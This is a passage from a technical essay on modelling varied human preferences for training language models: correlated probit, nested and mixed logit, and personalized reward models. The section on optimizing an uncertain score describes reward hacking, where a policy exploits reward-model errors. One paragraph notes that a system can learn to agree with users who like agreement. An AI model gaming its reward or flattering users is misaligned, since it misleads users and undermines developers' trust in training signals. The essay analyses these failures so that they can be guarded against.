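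Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, and people differ only in their weight $u$ on detail. The balanced response has $\phi = 0$, and its utility is set to zero. The detailed response has $\mu = 0.2$ and $\phi = 1$, and the terse one has $\mu = -0.1$ and $\phi = -1$. On each of three earlier prompts, one user chose a terse response over an equally popular detailed one. Those choices were noisy, so a person with weight $u$ would have picked the detailed response with probability $\Phi(u)$. The scores below leave out momentary noise.

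| Target | Balanced | Detailed | Terse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Detailed |
| Posterior mean for this user | 0 | −0.83 | 0.93 | Terse |
| Utility that 90% of people exceed | 0 | −1.08 | −1.38 | Balanced |

If the developer can show an unknown user two responses, the best pair is the detailed one and the terse one. The user's favourite of the two then has an expected utility of 0.86, compared with 0.51 for the balanced and detailed pair and 0.35 for the balanced and terse pair.

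**Mean utility.** If the policy $\pi$ doesn't know who the user is, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\mu(x) + \phi(x) \cdot u\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\mu(x)] ,$$

because $u$ averages to zero and is independent of what the policy writes. All of $\phi$ disappears, and the best policy is the same whatever the correlations are. The developer has gone back to one universal utility, which is what Cherapanamjeri and colleagues object to in the logit.

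Modelling correlations can still improve the estimate of $\mu$. In the earlier example with three colours, a standard reward model put red first, while a model with correlated tastes could match the data and put blue first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that direct preference optimization follows the Borda count when people's preferences differ, so it does not maximize their average reward. A correlated probit fitted to three-way data would estimate that average if utilities are Gaussian. After the fit, the correlations matter only if the system adapts to a person, offers a set of responses or accounts for the spread of utilities.

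**Posterior mean.** If the system has a history $H$ of the user's choices, the expected utility of a new response is

$$r_H(x) = \mu(x) + \phi(x) \cdot m , \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[u \mid H] .$$

With the usual penalty for drift, the best policy for this user is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\, e^{r_H(x)/\beta}$. Training a separate policy for every user would take too much compute, but a developer could train one policy that takes $m$ as an extra input. The developer could instead train the policy on $\mu$, sample several responses to each prompt and show the user the one with the highest $r_H$. This needs no further training, but it fails if the policy has learned to write only detailed responses, because there will be no terse ones to pick.

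**Expected best of a set.** The value of a displayed set depends on the combination of responses, so it can't be divided into a fixed score for each one. A simple method is to start with the response that has the highest mean, then repeatedly add the candidate that most raises the expected best. In the example, this method picks the detailed response first and then the terse one.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies sets of responses without assuming Gaussian utilities. A policy writes $k$ independent responses and wins if the user likes at least one of them as much as a rival's single response. Cai and Zheng prove that some policy wins with probability at least $k/(k+1)$ against any rival, and that no method can guarantee more. Four responses therefore guarantee 80%. The proof uses a game in which $k+1$ players each write one response. If they all use the same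 policy, each writes the user's favourite with probability $1/(k+1)$, by symmetry. Cai and Zheng show that for some policy, no player can improve on this by writing something else, so a rival facing $k$ responses from that policy wins with probability at most $1/(k+1)$.

Standard training can waste the extra responses. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A policy that always writes the majority's answer loses to the minority's answer 49% of the time, however many samples the user sees. If the policy wrote each answer half the time, four samples would include the minority's answer 94% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a method that aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, can collapse in this way. Their measure uses only which response people prefer, so it doesn't need the untestable assumption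 about strength of preference that the expected best relies on. A developer could still use covariances to choose a varied set of responses instead of relying on independent samples.

A developer who worries about serving some users badly can train on a low quantile of utility across people, $\mu(x) + \Phi^{-1}(q)\, s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the response's utility across people. With $q = 0.1$, this is the utility that 90% of people exceed. However, $s(x)$ depends on the convention for the zero point of utility. The example avoided this problem by measuring all utilities relative to the balanced response, and a developer could similarly use a standard answer to each prompt as the reference.

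Fang and colleagues fix the zero point and the unit with extra labels, which record whether a response is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it is above a higher one $\tau_2$. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people would put it above each threshold, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)} , \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\, \Phi^{-1}(q_1) .$$

For thresholds of 0 and 1, shares of 84% and 50% give a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

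This kind of caution protects people with unusual tastes. Caution about errors in the fitted model requires a different standard deviation that shrinks as the developer collects more data. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) takes this second approach, calculating confidence bounds for rewards that depend on the user and then choosing a policy using pessimistic values.

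### Inferring one user's tastes

Once the developer has fitted $\mu$ and $\phi$ to the population, the system can estimate a user's $u$ from their choices. Suppose the history consists of pairwise comparisons, and in comparison $t$ the user preferred $a_t$ to $b_t$. Let $\delta_t = \mu(a_t) - \mu(b_t)$ and $d_t = \phi(a_t) - \phi(b_t)$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the noise in one comparison. The procedure is a form of data augmentation:

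1. Start from the prior $u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, which describes the whole population, and draw a value of $u$.
2. Turn each choice into a constraint. The user's lead for $a_t$ over $b_t$ is $g_t = \delta_t + d_t \cdot u + \text{noise}$, and it must be positive. Without noise, each constraint would confine $u$ to one side of a plane, which is called a half-space.
3. Given the current $u$, draw each lead $g_t$ from its normal distribution, keeping only positive values.
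4. Given those leads, draw a new $u$ from

$$\mathcal{N}\Big( V \sum_t \frac{d_t (g_t - \delta_t)}{\tau^2},\; V \Big), \qquad V = \Big( I + \sum_t \frac{d_t d_t^\top}{\tau^2} \Big)^{-1} .$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, discard the early draws and average the rest to get $m$.
6. Score each new response as $\mu(x) + \phi(x) \cdot m$. The draws of $u$ also give this user's quantiles and the expected best of any set.

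Choosing a favourite among three responses adds two constraints, one for each response it beat, and both include the winner's noise term. The amount of computation depends on the number of features and choices, but not on the number of responses the language model could write. The procedure remains practical for long histories, unlike rejection sampling.

In the example with one feature, after the user chooses a detailed response $k$ times in a row, the density of $u$ is proportional to the standard normal density times $\Phi(u)^k$. This is the density of the largest of $k+1$ standard normal draws. The probability that the user picks the detailed response next time is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

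| Detailed responses chosen in a row | Estimated $u$ | Remaining standard deviation | Chance of choosing detailed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

A new user has $m = 0$, so the system starts from the average scores, and the prior makes it depart from them gradually. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds similar behaviour into a neural network, which gives its estimate of the user less influence when the evidence about their preferences is weak. A cautious system that used the 10% quantile would depart from the average even more slowly. For the user who kept choosing terse responses, it would favour the balanced response after two choices and the terse one only after three.

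### Wrong guesses about a person

The table is right only if the noise in each choice is independent. Suppose a user makes all nine choices in one sitting, and the noise is a passing mood that affects them all equally and varies as much as lasting taste. The nine choices then contain no more information than one. The estimate of $u$ should be 0.56 instead of 1.54, and the chance that the user chooses the detailed response in another sitting is 0.67 instead of 0.91. Treating the three pairs in one ranking as independent evidence causes the same kind of error.

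Personalization can also make mistakes hard to correct. If the system infers that a user likes detail and shows only detailed drafts, then $d_t$ is close to zero in every later comparison, and the user's choices provide almost no evidence about whether the inference was right. Occasionally showing a different draft would help. A system could also choose the most informative comparisons, as the simulated learner does in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026). But that learner chooses its questions and interprets the answers using the same assumed model of how people respond, so a mistake in the model can distort both.

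A correctly fitted correlation can still lead to stereotyping. Suppose a taste for casual language correlates at 0.6 with left-leaning politics across the population. If a user chooses the casual response three times, the model puts the probability that they lean left at 75%, although none of those choices involved politics. A system that uses the posterior mean will favour left-leaning responses for all such users, including the quarter who lean right. Predicting one taste from another is the purpose of the model, so better data won't remove this problem. The developer could prevent choices about style from affecting scores on political prompts, but this would make the predictions somewhat less accurate.

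If agreement with the user's opinions is one of the features in $\phi$, the system can learn to agree with people who like agreement. It may be safer to personalize only features such as length and tone, and to score accuracy the same way for everyone.

### Optimizing an uncertain score

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. How it can do this depends on the training target. The personalized score $\mu(x) + \phi(x) \cdot m$ is linear in $\phi$, so for a user with $m = 1.54$ each extra unit of detail adds 1.54 to the score, even far beyond the detail of any response that people have judged. The penalty for drift limits this, but the score itself does not penalize a response for being too long.

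Training on the expected best of a set favours divisive responses, which have a large variance, and also responses whose variance the model overestimates. Suppose a set contains a response that everyone values at 0, and the policy adds one with a mean of −1. If the new response's true standard deviation is 1, the set's value rises by 0.08. If the fitted model wrongly puts the standard deviation at 4, the value appears to rise by 1.15. Training on a low quantile instead favours bland responses and those whose variance the model underestimates.

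Fang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on what happens in training. Their reward model gives each response a Gaussian mean and variance but has no covariances between responses. They used it to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They judged the results on 500 held-out prompts using a larger public reward model, UltraRM-13b. The plain Gaussian model did about as well as a Bradley-Terry model when each was used only to pick the best of several samples. Under PPO, the plain Gaussian model's results soon got worse, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking, while the versions with threshold labels stayed stable.

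Lower quantiles also gave better results when the researchers picked the best of several samples. This supports caution about uncertain scores, but it is little evidence of whether lower quantiles serve people with unusual tastes, because the judge was a single reward model that gave each response one score.

The threshold labels came from a strong existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges, so they also gave the new model extra information about quality. They may have helped for that reason, and not because of anything to do with variance. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels would have been a useful comparison. The results also varied by benchmark. After training on MultiPref, the version with labels from the existing reward model scored 82.1% on one benchmark, where Bradley-Terry scored 71.7%, but on another it scored 56.3% and Bradley-Terry scored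 59.3%.

Other recent methods with similar names or aims address different problems. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between reward signals, such as whether a program runs and whether it passes its tests, to avoid counting the same signal twice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, which learns how the sensitivity of preferences varies across a population. Neither method models whether people who like one response also like another.

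A developer who trains a language model on a correlated probit will probably need to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this as an option in ordinary RLHF, where the developer refines the reward model using people's judgments of the updated model's responses. With a correlated probit, the new data would have to include three-way choices as well as pairs, because if the policy has learned to exploit a wrong variance or covariance, the pairwise shares for its responses may not reveal the error.

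## Other models of varied preferences

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have built many other models of varied preferences. They differ in the patterns they can express, the data they need and the computation they take. With most of them, as with the correlated probit, opposing tastes can cancel out in anonymous pairwise comparisons.

### Nested logit

A nested logit sorts similar options into groups, or nests. A person's shocks are correlated within a nest and independent across nests. Each nest $m$ has a parameter $\lambda_m$, and any two options in the nest have a correlation of $1 - \lambda_m^2$. Within the nest, people choose by a softmax of the scores divided by $\lambda_m$. The nest as a whole competes with the other nests in an ordinary softmax, with the score

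$$V_m = \lambda_m \ln \sum_{k \in m} e^{\mu_k / \lambda_m} .$$

If every $\lambda_m$ is 1, the model is the plain logit. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* notes that the model is a random utility model if every $\lambda_m$ lies between 0 and 1.

In the bus example, the two red buses share a nest and the blue bus has its own. With equal scores of zero, the red nest scores $\lambda \ln 2$, so the blue bus gets a share of

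$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{\lambda}} ,$$

a formula that Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives for a car and two buses. A correlation of 0.9 means that $\lambda$ is 0.316, which gives the blue bus 0.445. The correlated probit gave it 0.450. The nested logit needs no simulation, even for a menu of 100 options, but Bierlaire warns that its log-likelihood is generally not concave, so an optimizer may miss the best fit.

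Unlike the correlated probit, a nested logit can sometimes learn correlations from anonymous pairs. Suppose the first red bus beats the blue bus 60% of the time and the second red bus beats it 50% of the time. A plain logit then predicts that the first red bus will beat the second 60% of the time. In a nested logit, the log-odds between the two red buses are $1/\lambda$ times as large, so with a correlation of 0.9 the first beats the second 78% of the time. An analyst who observes 78% can calculate the correlation from it, because the model gives every utility the same variance and allows no correlation across nests. The correlation can't be calculated this way if all the options in a nest have equal scores.

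The nests are also the model's main weakness. Each option belongs to exactly one nest. A detailed formal response resembles a detailed casual one in length and a terse formal one in tone, but it can share a nest with only one of them. Correlations between options also can't be negative. The analyst has to know the nests in advance or find them in the data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a result of Benson, Kumar and Tomkins that the number of statistical tests needed to find them grows at least quadratically with the number of options.

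### Mixed logit

In a mixed logit, each person chooses by a softmax, but the weights inside the softmax vary from person to person. If option $i$ has features $x_i$ and the weights $\beta$ have distribution $G$ across people, then

$$P(i \mid R) = \int \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}\, dG(\beta) .$$

The model therefore has two sources of randomness, the tastes in $\beta$ and a separate Gumbel shock for each option. In *Mixture Models*, Bierlaire describes the version with normally distributed tastes as a way to combine the probit's flexibility with the logit's tractability.

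*Mixtures of models*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL, adds the same random normal term to the utility of every option in a nest. We can apply this to the buses by giving the red buses one term and the blue bus another. The table shows the blue bus's share when all three buses have equal average utilities and equal variances.

| Correlation between the red buses | Nested logit | Mixed logit | Correlated probit |
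|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.57 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.394 |
| 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| 0.99 | 0.483 | 0.485 | 0.484 |

The three models differ by about one percentage point at most, so an analyst would need thousands of choices to tell them apart on this menu.

The best-known argument for the mixed logit is a theorem by McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*. For any random utility model that meets certain conditions, and any margin of error above zero, some mixed logit has choice probabilities that are all within that margin. The main conditions are:

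- The recorded attributes of options and people stay within fixed bounds, and menus have a maximum size.
- No two options on a menu have the same recorded attributes, or come arbitrarily close to having the same ones.
- Utility is a bounded, continuous function of the recorded attributes and the unobserved influences.
- Ties have zero probability.

The proof approximates each person's utility by a polynomial in the attributes, with coefficients that vary across people. It then adds Gumbel shocks small enough to change very few choices.

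McFadden and Train point out that the theorem doesn't show how many terms an analyst needs or guarantee that data can determine them. They also note that if random tastes explain utility exactly, the estimates grow without limit, because larger coefficients make the Gumbel shocks relatively smaller and so always fit better. A mixed logit with a normal coefficient for every option would have this problem if people's utilities were exactly Gaussian. McFadden and Train think the problem is rare in practice, since a fitted model almost always leaves some variation in utility unexplained. For language models, the condition that options be distinct is more troublesome, because two paraphrases may have nearly identical recorded features.

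Train (2012) writes in *Mixed Logit* that the model allows unrestricted substitution patterns. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that this depends on the options' features. With a fixed set of $n$ options, a mixed logit can approximate every random utility model on all menus only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. This generally requires at least $n-1$ features, but many published models use far fewer.

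For example, suppose a terse, an average and a detailed response score −1, 0 and 1 on detail, the only feature. Half of people like the average response best. The other half like it least, and they divide evenly over which extreme is better. In a mixed logit, the three response probabilities of any one person satisfy

$$\frac{P(\text{terse})\, P(\text{detailed})}{P(\text{average})^2} = k ,$$

where $k$ depends on the fixed scores but not on the person's weight on detail. The people who like the average response best need $k$ to be close to zero, and the others need it to be very large. No distribution of weights can satisfy both groups. A correlated probit handles this population easily, because the average response is like the blue bus and the two extremes are like the red buses. The mixed logit can handle it too if the analyst adds squared detail as a second feature.

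The 2026 paper applies its theorem to DVD sales, using four products with two features. A mixed logit with those features has trouble approximating half of the 24 possible rankings. In particular, the model can't predict that many buyers of product 1 will switch to product 3 when a shop removes product 1. The paper describes a hypothetical retailer who relies on the model, removes product 2 instead, and loses a quarter of the customers.

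We can compute a mixed logit's choice probabilities by drawing many values of $\beta$ and averaging the softmaxes, which is easy even for large menus. McFadden and Train cite two simulation studies in which a mixed logit approximated a probit as accurately and quickly as the GHK simulator did.

### Mixtures of a few types

If $\beta$ can take only a few values, the population consists of a few types of people, each with its own softmax. Economists call this a latent class model, and the soft choice model of Xu and colleagues has the same form. A latent class model with three types and 100 options has 299 free parameters, compared with 5,048 for a correlated probit.

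A model with separate types suits a sharply divided population. In the earlier example of people who lean left or right, a correlated probit predicted a 97% chance of another left-leaning choice after nine in a row, but the true figure was 90%. A mixture of two types gives exactly 90%. A mixture can also represent the three camps whose majority preferences form a cycle. If each type gives its three responses weights of 100, 10 and 1, every majority in the cycle is 61%, and more extreme weights bring it close to two thirds.

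Near-copies remain a problem because every type still chooses by a softmax. In the earlier population, dog people give "dog" nine times the weight of each cat word, and cat people do the reverse. "Dog" wins half the time against one cat word, but 26% of the time against nine. That is better than the 10% a plain logit with equal scores would give, but still far from 50%.

As with the correlated probit, an analyst needs either choices from larger menus or several answers from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem on ternary preferences covers mixtures of this kind when the options have known, varied features.

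### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people choose by elimination rather than by adding up the merits of each option. They pick an aspect, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option remains. In an example from *Elimination by aspects*, a traveller first drops all hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews. In Tversky's model, the order of aspects is random, but more important aspects are more likely to come early.

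With two options, only the aspects that one has and the other lacks matter. If $v$ is the total importance of a set of aspects, Indiana University's *Heuristic Choice Models* gives the formula

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{v(\text{aspects only in } A)}{v(\text{aspects only in } A) + v(\text{aspects only in } B)} ,$$

which the psychologist Frank Restle had published about a decade before Tversky's model.

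Suppose the blue bus has aspects of its own with a total importance of 10. The two red buses share aspects with a total importance of 9, and each also has its own aspect with an importance of 1. The choice between any two buses is then 50/50. When all three are available, the importances add up to $10 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 21$, so the probability of choosing the blue bus is 10/21, or 0.476. It would be 1/3 if the red buses shared no aspects and 1/2 if they shared all of them.

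Elimination by aspects is a random utility model, although Cherapanamjeri and colleagues present it as a different class of model. If each person drew the whole order of aspects in advance, that order would rank all the options, and the person would pick the highest-ranked option on any menu. The choice probabilities would be the same as if they drew one aspect at a time. Elimination by aspects therefore can't produce the attraction effect either.

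The model's flexibility makes it hard to estimate. In its general form, any group of options may share an aspect that the rest lack, which allows $2^n - 2$ aspects for $n$ options. Ten options allow 1,022 aspects, but all their pairs and triples provide only 285 independent choice shares. An analyst would need choices from larger menus or a short list of known aspects.

### Reward models for individual users

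If a developer knows who gave each answer, the reward model can learn each user's tastes directly. LoRe does this with separate weights for each user. André Barreto and colleagues proposed a similar design in 2025 that learns its features from many people and then fits only the weights for a new user. In variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a neural network summarises several of a user's past comparisons as a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input.

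These methods are closely related to the factor form of the correlated probit. LoRe fits weights separately for each user, so it can represent clusters of preferences of any shape. However, it needs several answers from each user, because weights fitted to a single comparison can match that answer perfectly without predicting any others. A correlated probit can learn from different people who each answer only once.

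The experiments of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues allow a rough comparison on the same data, because they include matrix completion, which also learns a list of numbers for each person from linked answers. With full histories for training, the three-way probit was more accurate in nine of the 16 comparisons on human data, matrix completion in four, and they tied in three. The gap was never more than two percentage points. Matrix completion might have done better if the researchers had fitted such a list to each new person in the test, as LoRe does.

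Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, trains a reward model to predict a distribution of utility for each response instead of a single score, and it needs no user identities. One version predicts a mean and a variance and fits them to pairwise comparisons, which makes it a probit model with unequal variances and no correlations. The method's main use is to find responses that people judge by different standards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so that a developer can treat them with caution.

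Separate variances can reproduce the three-bus example, as an earlier section showed, but they fail with two blue buses and two red ones. People differ little about buses of the same colour and a lot about buses of different colours. Without correlations, small differences within each colour require all four variances to be small, but large differences between colours require some of them to be large. Gaussian utilities can therefore represent this pattern only if they are correlated.

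### Preferences without utilities

A general preference model takes in two responses together and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, without giving either a score. Its prediction for one pair doesn't constrain its predictions for other pairs, so it can represent any pattern of pairwise shares, including cycles.

Cycles can arise in a population of people who each have transitive preferences, like the three camps, or within one person. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed that under certain experimental conditions people make consistent and predictable choices that form a cycle. A random utility model with lasting tastes can't represent such a person, whatever the distribution of utilities.

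Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested how cyclic preferences affect training. They simulated three people whose rankings of red, blue and green made each colour beat one rival by two votes to one and lose to the other. They then trained Gemma 2 2B on the resulting pairs in two ways. Standard RLHF produced a model that always named the same colour, in this case green. The method that approximates a maximal lottery produced a model that named each colour about a third of the time.

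A correlated probit can't match these data. When fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each of the three pairs, it can at best approach two ties and one correct majority, and which majority it gets right is arbitrary.

Maximal lotteries also solve part of the red-bus problem without learning any correlations. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that these lotteries are clone-consistent, meaning that adding near-copies of one option doesn't change the probability of the other options. So a developer worried only about paraphrases distorting the policy may not need three-way data.

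A general preference model doesn't model choices from menus of three or more responses, so it can't predict which response a user will choose from a list or estimate the value of a set. It also can't use one choice to predict another unless it takes in information about the user. Finally, it has to compare candidates in pairs. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, while a reward model needs 16.

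### The case for the plain logit

The logit needs only anonymous pairwise comparisons, which developers already have. It assigns one score to each response, a simple formula gives its probabilities, and when the scores are linear, an optimizer will find the best fit. Every model above lacks at least one of these advantages.

One can also argue that IIA isn't always a mistake. Train (2012), in *GEV*, a chapter on the family of models that includes the nested logit, notes that IIA can be the natural result of a well-specified model. If the scores capture everything systematic about a choice, the remaining shocks may well be independent. This argument is good when the reward model takes in a description of the user, but much weaker when the annotators are anonymous, because the scores can't include tastes that the developer knows nothing about.

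The strongest argument is that, on the human data of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, the logit was as accurate as the three-way probit in 14 of 16 comparisons. This can happen even when correlations are real. Suppose utilities are Gaussian and a user's history explains a fifth of the variance, across people, in the difference in utility between two responses. If the mean difference is zero, using the history raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. If it is half a standard deviation, accuracy rises from 69% to 72%. If it is a full standard deviation, accuracy rises only from 84.1% to 84.3%, because the response with the higher mean utility is usually the right guess whatever the user's history.

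Bierlaire's lecture slides contain a similar example, with 2,544 choices among flight itineraries. In the nested logit, the estimated correlation between the two kinds of one-stop flight was about 0.70, and the model fit the data clearly and significantly better than the plain logit. Yet the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the chosen itineraries rose only from 0.526 with the plain logit to 0.530 with the nested logit.

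The case for the logit is weaker when menus contain near-copies, when a system shows a user several responses, or when people disagree strongly about responses of similar average quality. Such disagreement is more likely over political commentary and writing style than over arithmetic or working code.

### Choosing between the models

The table compares the models on patterns, data and computation.

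| Model | What it can't express | Data that can be enough | Computing a choice from a large menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Correlated tastes | Anonymous pairs | Simple formula |
| Nested logit | Overlapping groups, negative correlations | Anonymous pairs, if the nests are known and scores differ within them | Formula |
| Mixed logit | Tastes that its features leave out | Three-way choices with varied features, or linked answers | Average over simulated people |
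| Mixture of a few types | Near-copies, if types choose noisily | Three-way choices with varied features, or linked answers | A few softmaxes |
| Elimination by aspects | The attraction effect | Choices from large menus, or known aspects | Slow unless aspects are few |
| Individual user weights | Tastes that its features leave out | Several answers per user | Simple formula for each user |
| General preference model | Choices from three or more | Anonymous pairs | Not defined |
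| Correlated probit | Separate camps, cycles | Anonymous three-way rankings | Simulation |

A correlated probit is the best choice when the set of options is known and each option appears in many three-way rankings by people the developer can't identify, such as in a survey of which of 20 response styles people like. The correlations are also useful because they show which styles can replace each other and which appeal to different people. A mixed logit with a random coefficient for every style would give similar results, but its Gumbel noise adds another quantity to estimate.

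When each user has made dozens of choices, individual weights are a better option, because the developer can learn a person's tastes without assuming that the population is Gaussian. If the answers fall into a few clear groups, a mixture of types will need fewer parameters and make better predictions for committed members of each group. Before fitting a model, a developer can check for cycles by looking for three responses where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by more than sampling error can explain. If such cycles are common and the aim is a single policy for everyone, a general preference model is the safer choice.
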